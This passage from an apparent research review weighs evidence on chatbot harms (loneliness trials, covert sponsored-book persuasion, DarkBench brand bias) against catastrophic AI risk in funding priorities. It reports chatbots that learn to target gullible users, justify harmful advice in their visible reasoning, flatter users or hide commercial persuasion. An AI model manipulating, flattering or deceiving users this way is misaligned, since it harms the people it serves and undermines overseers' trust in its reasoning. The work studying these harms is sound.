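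The better-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so the study can't show that heavy use caused any of this. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both become lonelier and chatted more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues say the slight fall in average loneliness over the month could be due to holidays or the season.

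A later British trial filled part of this gap. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

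At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. People with warm versions became more attached to them even as they enjoyed them less. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and sadness rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

Four weeks of conversations produced no detectable benefit to psychological or social health. This casts doubt on the assumption that people return to a chatbot because it does them good, though it is weaker than evidence of harm. A company choosing between versions by first-day ratings would also overestimate how much users will like the warm one a month later. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 became steadily warmer in this sense, by about one point a year on a ten-point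 scale.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews earlier studies and suggests that the effects of companions depend on users' circumstances and how they use the companions.

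If so, averages could hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot badly affects 2% of its users, the share that Williams and colleagues made gameable. A trial the size of the MIT and OpenAI study would include about 20 such users, or roughly two in each of its nine groups, so the researchers would be unlikely to notice.

### Selling through the answer

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the best commercial experiment. The researchers invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a free e-book from a real catalogue. They secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", and promoted these in five ways. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were, or zero if they identified none.

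| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

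People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate. A warning and labels lowered the rate by less than 6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made people less likely to notice, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive. The results were similar for all five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

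It is less clear that anyone was worse off. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. After the researchers explained the trick, the share who kept their book was about 5 percentage points lower. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. A real advertiser might pay to promote an expensive loan or a poor insurance policy, and the same persuasion could then be costly.

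Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers. They tested it on 179 people, some of whom saw a notice that the answers contained advertising. About half of those who saw the notice still did not spot any advertisements. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any, but called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. A company that relied on user ratings might therefore conclude that its customers liked the advertisements.

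Both teams could do their studies without access to a company's data, but this also means the studies can't show what companies are doing. Tang and colleagues reported that Microsoft was already showing advertisements in Bing's chatbot, and that Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe used people's chat history to personalise advertisements. Salvi and colleagues reported that by April 2026 major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, after chat advertising had earlier been described as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". A labelled advertisement beside an answer is probably closer to the second row of the table than the third. The greater danger is that the chatbot's own advice starts to favour the advertiser.

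The benchmark *DarkBench* tests for a simpler kind of steering, in which a chatbot favours its own maker. It put 660 prompts to 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and used three of those models to judge the replies. It found bias towards the maker's brand in 29% of the relevant replies, attempts to befriend the user in 77%, and sycophancy in 13%. Brand bias ranged from 1% for a small Mistral model to 64% for GPT-4.

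The developers wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use. A lonely user who asks a chatbot to be their friend, for example, will often get a friendly answer. The judges may also have been biased, since Google's Gemini was more lenient than the other two judges about brand bias in Gemini models. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows that brand bias varies greatly and is therefore not inevitable.

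### Why intent is hard to prove

A model's replies alone can't establish what its developer intended. *DarkBench* concludes that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but a model might recommend ChatGPT because its training text mentions ChatGPT more than any rival, or because users gave such answers a thumbs-up. A companion chatbot that begs a user to stay may be following a company's instructions, imitating romantic fiction or playing a character that another user wrote.

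The simulations by Williams and colleagues add to this problem, because their chatbot learned to target gullible people without being told to. When they let it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading a model's reasoning may not reveal what the training rewarded.

Company records would be much better evidence because they could show which reward signals a company used, what its tests found and whether managers kept a feature after learning that it hurt people. Regulators and opposing parties in lawsuits can demand these records. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai, and Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users.

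Those lawsuits drew attention to people the trials had left out, such as distressed teenagers who talk to a chatbot alone every night. The month-long studies recruited adults for short daily conversations, and the British team monitored its participants' welfare throughout. According to Kirk and colleagues, the lawsuits and the concerns behind them also led to urgent changes in safeguards, which few experiments have done.

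But a complaint gives one side's account, and lawyers have good reason to choose the most serious cases. Even a complete record of one person's conversations can't show how common such cases are, or what would have happened without the chatbot. Lawsuits are most useful for showing what a company knew, and for giving researchers a specific danger to look for.

### What keeps researchers away

With deployment data, researchers could answer many of the remaining questions, such as how the heaviest users respond to cliffhangers. Researchers outside the companies have had to use substitutes such as simulated users, invented shops and paid conversations. Some of the researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues distrusted companies' own studies because of the companies' commercial interests, but thought their data and staff were too valuable to ignore. Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits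 could arrange access to the data, with independent ethics review.

Long studies are expensive even without company data. The British trial planned 21 sessions for each of its 2,028 regular participants. If each session took ten minutes and paid $12 an hour, payments alone would total about $85,000, or $42 a person, more than ten times what Cheng and colleagues paid in their sycophancy experiments. De Freitas and colleagues paid $3 a person for their experiment on goodbyes, or about $3,500 before small bonuses. The length of a study therefore affects its cost more than the kind of harm does.

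Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study with human participants and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work produces a good result "and then it's done". Another said research in real settings could take ten times as long for a smaller sample. Companies also update their models so often that a chatbot may have changed before a study of it is published.

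Suitable participants are also hard to find. Respondents to the survey by Bo and colleagues rated this barrier at 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, below time and funding. One interviewee had to recruit several times for a study that needed particular qualifications because fraudulent applicants had signed up.

Ethics review was a smaller obstacle than researchers' complaints might suggest, with an average rating of 1.0. Technical researchers, who have less experience of it, rated it at 1.6. An interviewee said that waiting for approval can interrupt a project. The more serious problem is that a review board should refuse some of the most informative experiments. Nobody should train a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people and then give it to them, so researchers have to simulate the harm, test mild versions of it or study people it has already affected.

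Some of the reluctance is about methods. In the survey, technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than social scientists did. They had some grounds for this, since several interviewees criticised existing experiments as badly designed. But researchers in every group wanted to do more work with people than they were doing. This result may overstate the field's enthusiasm, because respondents were recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference.

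Funders can strengthen the preference for technical work without meaning to. Bo and colleagues argue that funding calls on technical topics discourage people from proposing human studies, and give the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as an example. One interviewee who reviews grant applications, however, had seen funders become more open to research on AI's social effects.

The institute also employs several of the researchers behind the persuasion and attachment trials, so government has been an important supporter of this work. Safety philanthropy has also contributed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, paid for *DarkBench*, and one of the lead researchers on the targeted-manipulation study was at MATS, the training programme that also supported early sycophancy research.

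Companies' incentives differ more clearly across these harms. Making a chatbot less flattering may lose a company a little user approval, but ending conversations sooner may directly reduce its revenue. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic reason for companies to encourage people to use their products less, so they favour public information and regulation. With advertising, steering users may be what advertisers are paying for, although a company that loses its users' trust will eventually have less to sell to advertisers.

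The table compares the four harms. It lists only the funders of the studies and grant programmes described so far, which are too few to represent the whole field. The costs cover payments to participants or basic computing, but not salaries.

| | Sycophancy | Manipulation | Engagement optimisation | Commercial harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Prompts with known answers; single conversations | Conversations with measured changes in belief and behaviour; records of susceptible users | Usage records and months of follow-up | Recommendations compared with and without a sponsor; advertising contracts and instructions to the model |
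| **Cost** | Under $1,000 for model tests; about $5,000 for short experiments | Low for simulations; much higher for trials with tens of thousands of people | About $3,500 for a single-conversation experiment; perhaps $85,000 for a month-long trial | Low for benchmarks; moderate for shopping experiments |
| **Usual funders** | AI companies, safety philanthropy | UK government, Google, safety training programmes | Universities, UK government, OpenAI | Universities, occasionally safety philanthropy |
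| **Commercial incentive to fix** | Strong for obvious flattery, weak for the ordinary level | Strong after a scandal, weak if few users are affected and ratings rise | Weak, except for tactics that drive users away | Weakest where steering brings in revenue; loss of trust sets a limit |

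## Where an extra dollar would do most good

A funder with another million dollars needs to know where the money would achieve most, rather than which harm from AI is worst overall. The answer depends on the size of each harm, how far research can reduce it, and how much others already spend on it.

### Three factors

Many AI safety funders compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the forum page *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* informally defines a problem as important if it affects many individuals deeply, tractable if a funder has clear ways to make progress on it, and neglected if it gets little attention from others, particularly other large donors.

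Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these ideas into quantities in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted this version, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors with three questions:

- Importance: how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
- Tractability: if people doubled the resources going to the problem, what share of it would they solve?
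- Neglectedness: how many resources does the problem already get? The fewer it gets, the larger the percentage increase from one more dollar.

The formula multiplies them:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying the ratios cancels "share of problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the good done per extra dollar.

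Neglectedness matters in this formula because of diminishing returns. People usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of the problem. Raising spending from $10 million to $20 million would then achieve as much as raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion on an equally large and tractable problem, for a hundredth of the cost.

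*Against neglectedness* points out that some projects yield little until every part is complete. For example, researchers might learn almost nothing from a trial too small to include many badly affected users. The essay also argues that neglectedness is weaker evidence than even a brief look at the problem. A funder probably learns more from reading five proposals on emotional dependence than from counting the papers on the subject.

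The results also depend on how broadly someone defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems, such as "combating malaria", tend to score better than broad ones, such as "global health". Similarly, "cliffhangers in companion apps" could easily outscore "risks from advanced AI", even if the best projects on each were equally good.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a funder has $1 million for research on either catastrophic risk or engagement harms. All the inputs in this table are invented. They cover the next five years, count only people alive today, and measure good in years of healthy life.

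| | Catastrophic risk | Engagement harms |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A 1% chance that 1 billion people die, losing 40 healthy years each | 2% of 1 billion users lose a tenth of a healthy year each |
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 400 million healthy years | 2 million healthy years |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 1% | 5% |
| Present resources | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
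| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| **Good done by the extra $1 million** | **4,000 healthy years** | **10,000 healthy years** |

Catastrophic risk is 200 times as important as engagement harms in this calculation, but it has 100 times the funding and is a fifth as tractable. An extra dollar would therefore do 2.5 times as much good if spent on engagement harms. This assumes that a small funding increase achieves a proportional share of what doubling the funding would achieve.

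No funder should rely on a lead that small. 80,000 Hours treats even a thirtyfold difference as a close call, because each input is so uncertain. Changing a single input can reverse the ranking:

| Change | Catastrophic risk | Engagement harms | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 10,000 | Engagement |
| The chance of catastrophe is 5% | 20,000 | 10,000 | Catastrophic risk |
| 0.5% of users are badly affected | 4,000 | 2,500 | Catastrophic risk |
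| Doubling engagement research solves only 1% | 4,000 | 2,000 | Catastrophic risk |
| Engagement harms already get $100 million | 4,000 | 1,000 | Catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic risk gets only $500 million | 8,000 | 10,000 | Engagement |

Some people in the field would reject 5% as a starting point. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes unaligned superintelligence as the default outcome of current trends. A funder who accepted that would put the chance of catastrophe far above 5%, and the expected harm from catastrophe would then exceed any plausible estimate of engagement harms.

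### What expert surveys can supply

Three recent surveys offer expert judgements to replace some of the invented numbers, but each covers only part of the formula.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could change their own. For each risk they knew about, they estimated the chance of each level of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no new safeguards.

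Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49. False information came fifth with 3.44, so the order at the top means little. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, the category closest to engagement harms, came 20th on severity but eighth when all the experts, including those from other specialities, each picked the three risks that worried them most. Manipulation has no clear rank because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes it alongside weapons development and hacking.

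The experts' probabilities may well be too high. Many volunteered for the survey, and they rated risks in their own specialities. Even with sensible new safeguards, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though they predate AI's rapid progress in 2026. The 1% in the worked comparison is above that range. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable or neglected each risk was, so their results can inform only the importance term.

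*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research, but not their neglectedness. Of those invited, 53 replied. Respondents chose areas they knew and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing over 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives each area a "promise" score out of 25.

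| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
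| Controlling access to a model's internal parameters | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |

Access control shows how much tractability matters. It tied for third on importance but fell to 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

Persuasion's third place is only weak encouragement for a doctoral student who wants to study manipulative chatbots, because persuasion shares its entry with scheming and deception, and only four people rated that entry. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, that area would have come sixth.

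The survey can't show that experts see little value in research on harms to users. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social research, and none of their 105 titles mentions sycophancy, engagement, dependence or advertising. They also dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. A funder who saw only the final ranking might assume that the missing topics had scored poorly.

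Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank security tasks separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance. An online hub of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Standards for testing AI systems with simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers work for a company that sells such tests. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and its independent reviewers knew about it.

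### The case for keeping the present focus

Supporters of the present focus begin with the scale of the worst outcomes. Most users could recover from a manipulative chatbot, and its maker could retrain it, but extinction is permanent and would prevent every later generation from existing. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) sets out the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of its future is astronomically great. Nick Bostrom calculated that, with enough future people at stake, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than a billion lives today.

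*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls the danger in such reasoning "Pascalian fanaticism", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide how we live. If a tiny chance of a vast payoff always takes priority, a funder would have to support any project whose promoters described a large enough payoff.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the case does not need tiny probabilities. It quotes Beckstead's view that, given so much uncertainty, people should not be very confident either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues also thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was far from negligible. But the chance that a particular grant prevents a catastrophe is a separate question. In the worked comparison, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, while the extra $1 million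 has a 1 in 10 million chance of averting it and an extra $1 billion would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Aviation regulators act on risks smaller than 1 in 10,000, so the doubt about tiny probabilities is more serious for a single small grant than for the field's whole budget.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction makes the future shorter and therefore less valuable to protect. This is a problem for people who stress the value of the future, because they often also think extinction is likely. If the risk is 20% in every century, a civilisation that survives today's danger can expect to last about five centuries (1 ÷ 0.2). At 1% a century, it can expect to last about 100, so averting the same disaster is worth 20 times as much.

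Supporters could answer that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad thinks this is the best way to rescue the argument, but *High risk, low reward* concludes that the evidence for it is weak. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests instead that the long-run risk may be well below the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Stern's rate implies that humanity will survive for about 1,000 more years on average, and Ng's implies about 10,000. A funder who found them equally credible would expect 5,500 years, so the more hopeful estimate affects the average much more. However, a funder who thinks extinction is that unlikely has less reason to worry about it now, unless AI makes the risk unusually high over the next few years.

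The current focus on catastrophic risk can be defended without appealing to the far future. The worked comparison counts only healthy years for people alive today, and a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to put catastrophic risk ahead.

Urgency strengthens the case for funding research on controlling AI systems. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now expects transformative AI sooner than before because of rapid gains in what models can do, the rise of coding agents and AI companies' growing revenue. A study of chatbots' use of cliffhangers could begin in 2030 and still help the people using chatbots then, but control research begun that year would be too late if a system had escaped its developers in 2028.

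But a short deadline also limits what alignment research can achieve. A new laboratory that needs two years to hire staff and a third to publish may finish too late, so urgency is a stronger reason to fund fast projects than to fund everything in the field. Delay harms users too, because a study in 2030 will do little for a fifteen-year-old who becomes dependent on a chatbot this year.

Supporters also say few donors will pay for this work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety and security in 2024. It reports that Coefficient can usually direct new donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants its main donors fund.

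This argument has weakened. If climate giving has not changed much, it is now only about five to eight times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions dozens of other funders whom Coefficient advises, some with billions to give. The higher cost-effectiveness also depends partly on who is giving. For example, a conservative policy group may benefit more from a conservative donor's dollar than from one of Moskovitz's. This is a good reason to find new donors, but it doesn't show that the next dollar from an existing donor should go to catastrophic risk.

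Finally, companies already face pressure from many other people over everyday harms. People have sued them, regulators have questioned them, health researchers study dependence, and customers can cancel their subscriptions. An AI system that is quietly getting out of control has no injured customers to complain until it is too late. 80,000 Hours tells people to consider whether markets, governments or other donors will solve a problem anyway. If this pressure were worth $90 million a year of research on engagement harms, counting it would reverse the ranking in the worked comparison.

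So far the pressure on AI companies has been slow and uneven. Saeri and colleagues compare AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where mandatory standards and legal liability push companies to protect the public. They find the equivalents for AI "nascent or absent". Pressure may be enough to fix a problem that becomes a scandal, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but it has not clearly reduced ordinary sycophancy. Courts and regulators also need evidence that a design harms people before they can act, so their interest could make research more valuable.

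AI companies and governments work on catastrophic risk too, so a fair comparison has to count outside effort on both sides.

### The case for moving money

Supporters of rebalancing point out that more than a billion people already use chatbots, so a harm that affects only one user in fifty reaches more than 20 million people. They argue that their case doesn't depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and that these users can't wait for the field to finish its other work.

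But not everyone who uses a chatbot is harmed by it. The month-long trials found small average effects or none, and no one has reliably measured how many people suffer serious harm. If the share is 0.5% rather than 2%, engagement research loses its lead in the worked comparison. This uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before moving large sums, but a good reason to fund better measurements. 80,000 Hours similarly says that early work on new problems helps people find out how pressing and solvable they are. A month-long trial could be worthwhile even if it showed that funders should spend their money elsewhere.

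The shortage of research on AI's effects on users is another argument for rebalancing. Of the safety papers Silva counted, 37.6% analyse the inside of a model and 21.4% design attacks, but only 0.4% audit a system. When so few people have worked on a subject, some of the best and cheapest studies probably haven't been done yet.

A field may also be small because the work is hard, so a neglected field is promising only if others have bad reasons for staying away. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think attempts would fail.

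Researchers who lack money for short experiments with people could run them with a small grant, so the shortage of these experiments looks fixable. Dependence that builds up over three years is harder to study because, even with funding, researchers would need three years to observe it.

Quick feedback also favours work on present harms. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that tight feedback loops let funders learn, adjust and become confident that their grants work. Researchers could remove cliffhangers from a chatbot for half its users and see within days whether those users left sooner. Nobody can run an equivalent test for extinction, because an alignment method might work well for years and then fail on the first system capable of defeating it.

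The difference is smaller than it first appears. Alignment researchers also get quick results when they test current models for deception or sycophancy. Engagement researchers can quickly measure how long people stay in a conversation, but not whether their friendships suffer over the following year. Berger also thinks the enormous potential benefit of reducing catastrophic risks can outweigh poor feedback. So quick feedback is a better reason to favour particular projects than to favour work on one kind of harm.

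The most persuasive argument for rebalancing is probably that companies profit from the behaviour, so they have little incentive to fund research showing that they should stop. Outside money is therefore less likely to duplicate work they would have funded anyway. Saeri and colleagues found the same mismatch for AI risks more generally. Their experts thought that users and the public were most vulnerable to these risks, but that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them.

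However, the profit motive also makes the problem less tractable. A company can read a convincing study of cliffhangers and keep using them. The research may help users only if a regulator, court or newspaper acts on it, in which case an extra dollar might do more good funding a lawsuit than funding another study. Companies also have a financial reason to neglect harms beyond the everyday ones. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to make a powerful model safer bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit.

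### How much money to move

Even a funder who accepted the case for rebalancing might not need to move much money. In the worked comparison, engagement research starts with $10 million, and each extra dollar does less good than the one before. If every doubling of funding achieves the same amount, an extra dollar does equal good in either field once engagement research has about $25 million. Reaching that point would mean moving $15 million, or 1.5% of the money for catastrophic risk.

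Coefficient first divides its budget according to how much weight it gives each set of values, then compares grants with a common unit only within each part. It does this because, Berger explains, a single unit for comparing people, animals and the far future usually gives all-or-nothing answers. A funder could divide its budget the same way to set aside a fixed share for people alive today, without deciding how many future lives their interests are worth.

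Research on chatbots would then compete with health programmes for funding. Berger says that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000, so $1 million would save about 200 people. If each gained 40 healthy years, the total would be 8,000 healthy years, close to the 10,000 calculated for engagement research from the invented figures. The health programmes are supported by much stronger evidence.

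## Disputes over attention, shared causes and who should decide

Better estimates of cost-effectiveness would not settle every objection to the field's priorities. Some critics think talk of extinction hides present harms, or that a few donors and companies have no right to choose for everyone else. Other researchers think it is partly a mistake to set present harms against future ones, because both have the same causes.

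### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru wrote that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. Replying to the open letter of March 2023, Gebru and colleagues warned that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

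Part of their complaint is that describing AI systems as minds makes people forget the companies that build and sell them. If a chatbot pressured the houseplant entrepreneur into signing a lease, someone who has read a lot about machines turning against people might see an early sign of a hostile AI, whereas Gebru and colleagues would hold the company responsible for its product. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's institute, DAIR, they argue that the people behind this drive use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

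Some safety advocates treat present harms as secondary. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. He was comparing the size of the problems, and his reply doesn't show that anyone stopped studying surveillance as a result.

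*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for the causal steps missing from the distraction argument. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests, more simply, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Another version holds that companies use future risks to steer public discussion away from present ones. The paper replies that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

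*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have.

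The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, and the last column gives the p-value corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
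|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by the third experiment's uncorrected p-value, the true change probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Reading a few headlines is therefore unlikely to cause a large distraction effect, but the experiments can't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

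### Why public concern is not a research budget

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the experiments when it treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate every harm highly, but a foundation that spends $10 million on one harm cannot spend it on another. The participants also had no grants to award or staff to assign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gets the interpretation about right. It counts the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

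Funding for research on one harm need not reduce funding for another, because fear of catastrophe has brought in donors who might otherwise have given nothing to AI research. Funding for critics also continued after the risk of extinction became news. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Ethics papers have kept a fairly steady share of papers at the main conferences while safety papers have multiplied. But that doesn't settle whether safety research has displaced ethics research, because nobody knows how much ethics research there would have been without the growth of safety.

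Britain is a better example for the critics. Its AI institute stopped working on bias in 2025 but continued to work on loss of control, so one institution's attention did narrow. But ministers justified the change on grounds of national security and crime, and fear of extinction may have had little to do with it. A proper test would follow funders over time and check whether those that started funding work on catastrophic risk then cut their other AI grants more than similar funders that did not.

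The experiments also did not test the complaint about blame. Researchers could test it quite cheaply by giving people the same two sets of headlines, then describing a chatbot that harmed someone and asking who should pay compensation.

### Whether the harms share a cause

Minutes of use and thumbs-up clicks are easier to measure than whether a chatbot helped, but training it to raise them can encourage flattery and cliffhangers. Alignment researchers fear the same problem in much more capable systems. Developers would train a system to pursue a measurable substitute for what they want, the system would become extremely good at it, and people would be unable to notice or correct the difference. On this view, a chatbot that delays its warning about the houseplant plan is an early and fairly harmless case of AI pursuing the wrong target.

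*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose their influence without any system seizing power. AI could also make bad incentives more effective. For example, an employee told to write guilt-inducing messages to lonely customers might refuse or talk to a journalist, but a model trained to keep customers talking would probably write them.

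An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argued that present harms could worsen other threats to humanity, and called for research to estimate how likely this is. These are still mostly arguments about what might happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power.

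### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence from real use. The study was led from Anthropic, and two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers did not read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for three dangers:

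- the user might come to believe something false, as when Claude confirms that the government is following them
- the user might hand over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is a bad person
- the user might hand over a personal decision, for instance by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote

Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If there were 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

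These figures describe potential harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. In 0.018%, they had taken a step that did not reflect their values, and some who had sent a message drafted by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because many people who regretted the chatbot's advice would never return to say so.

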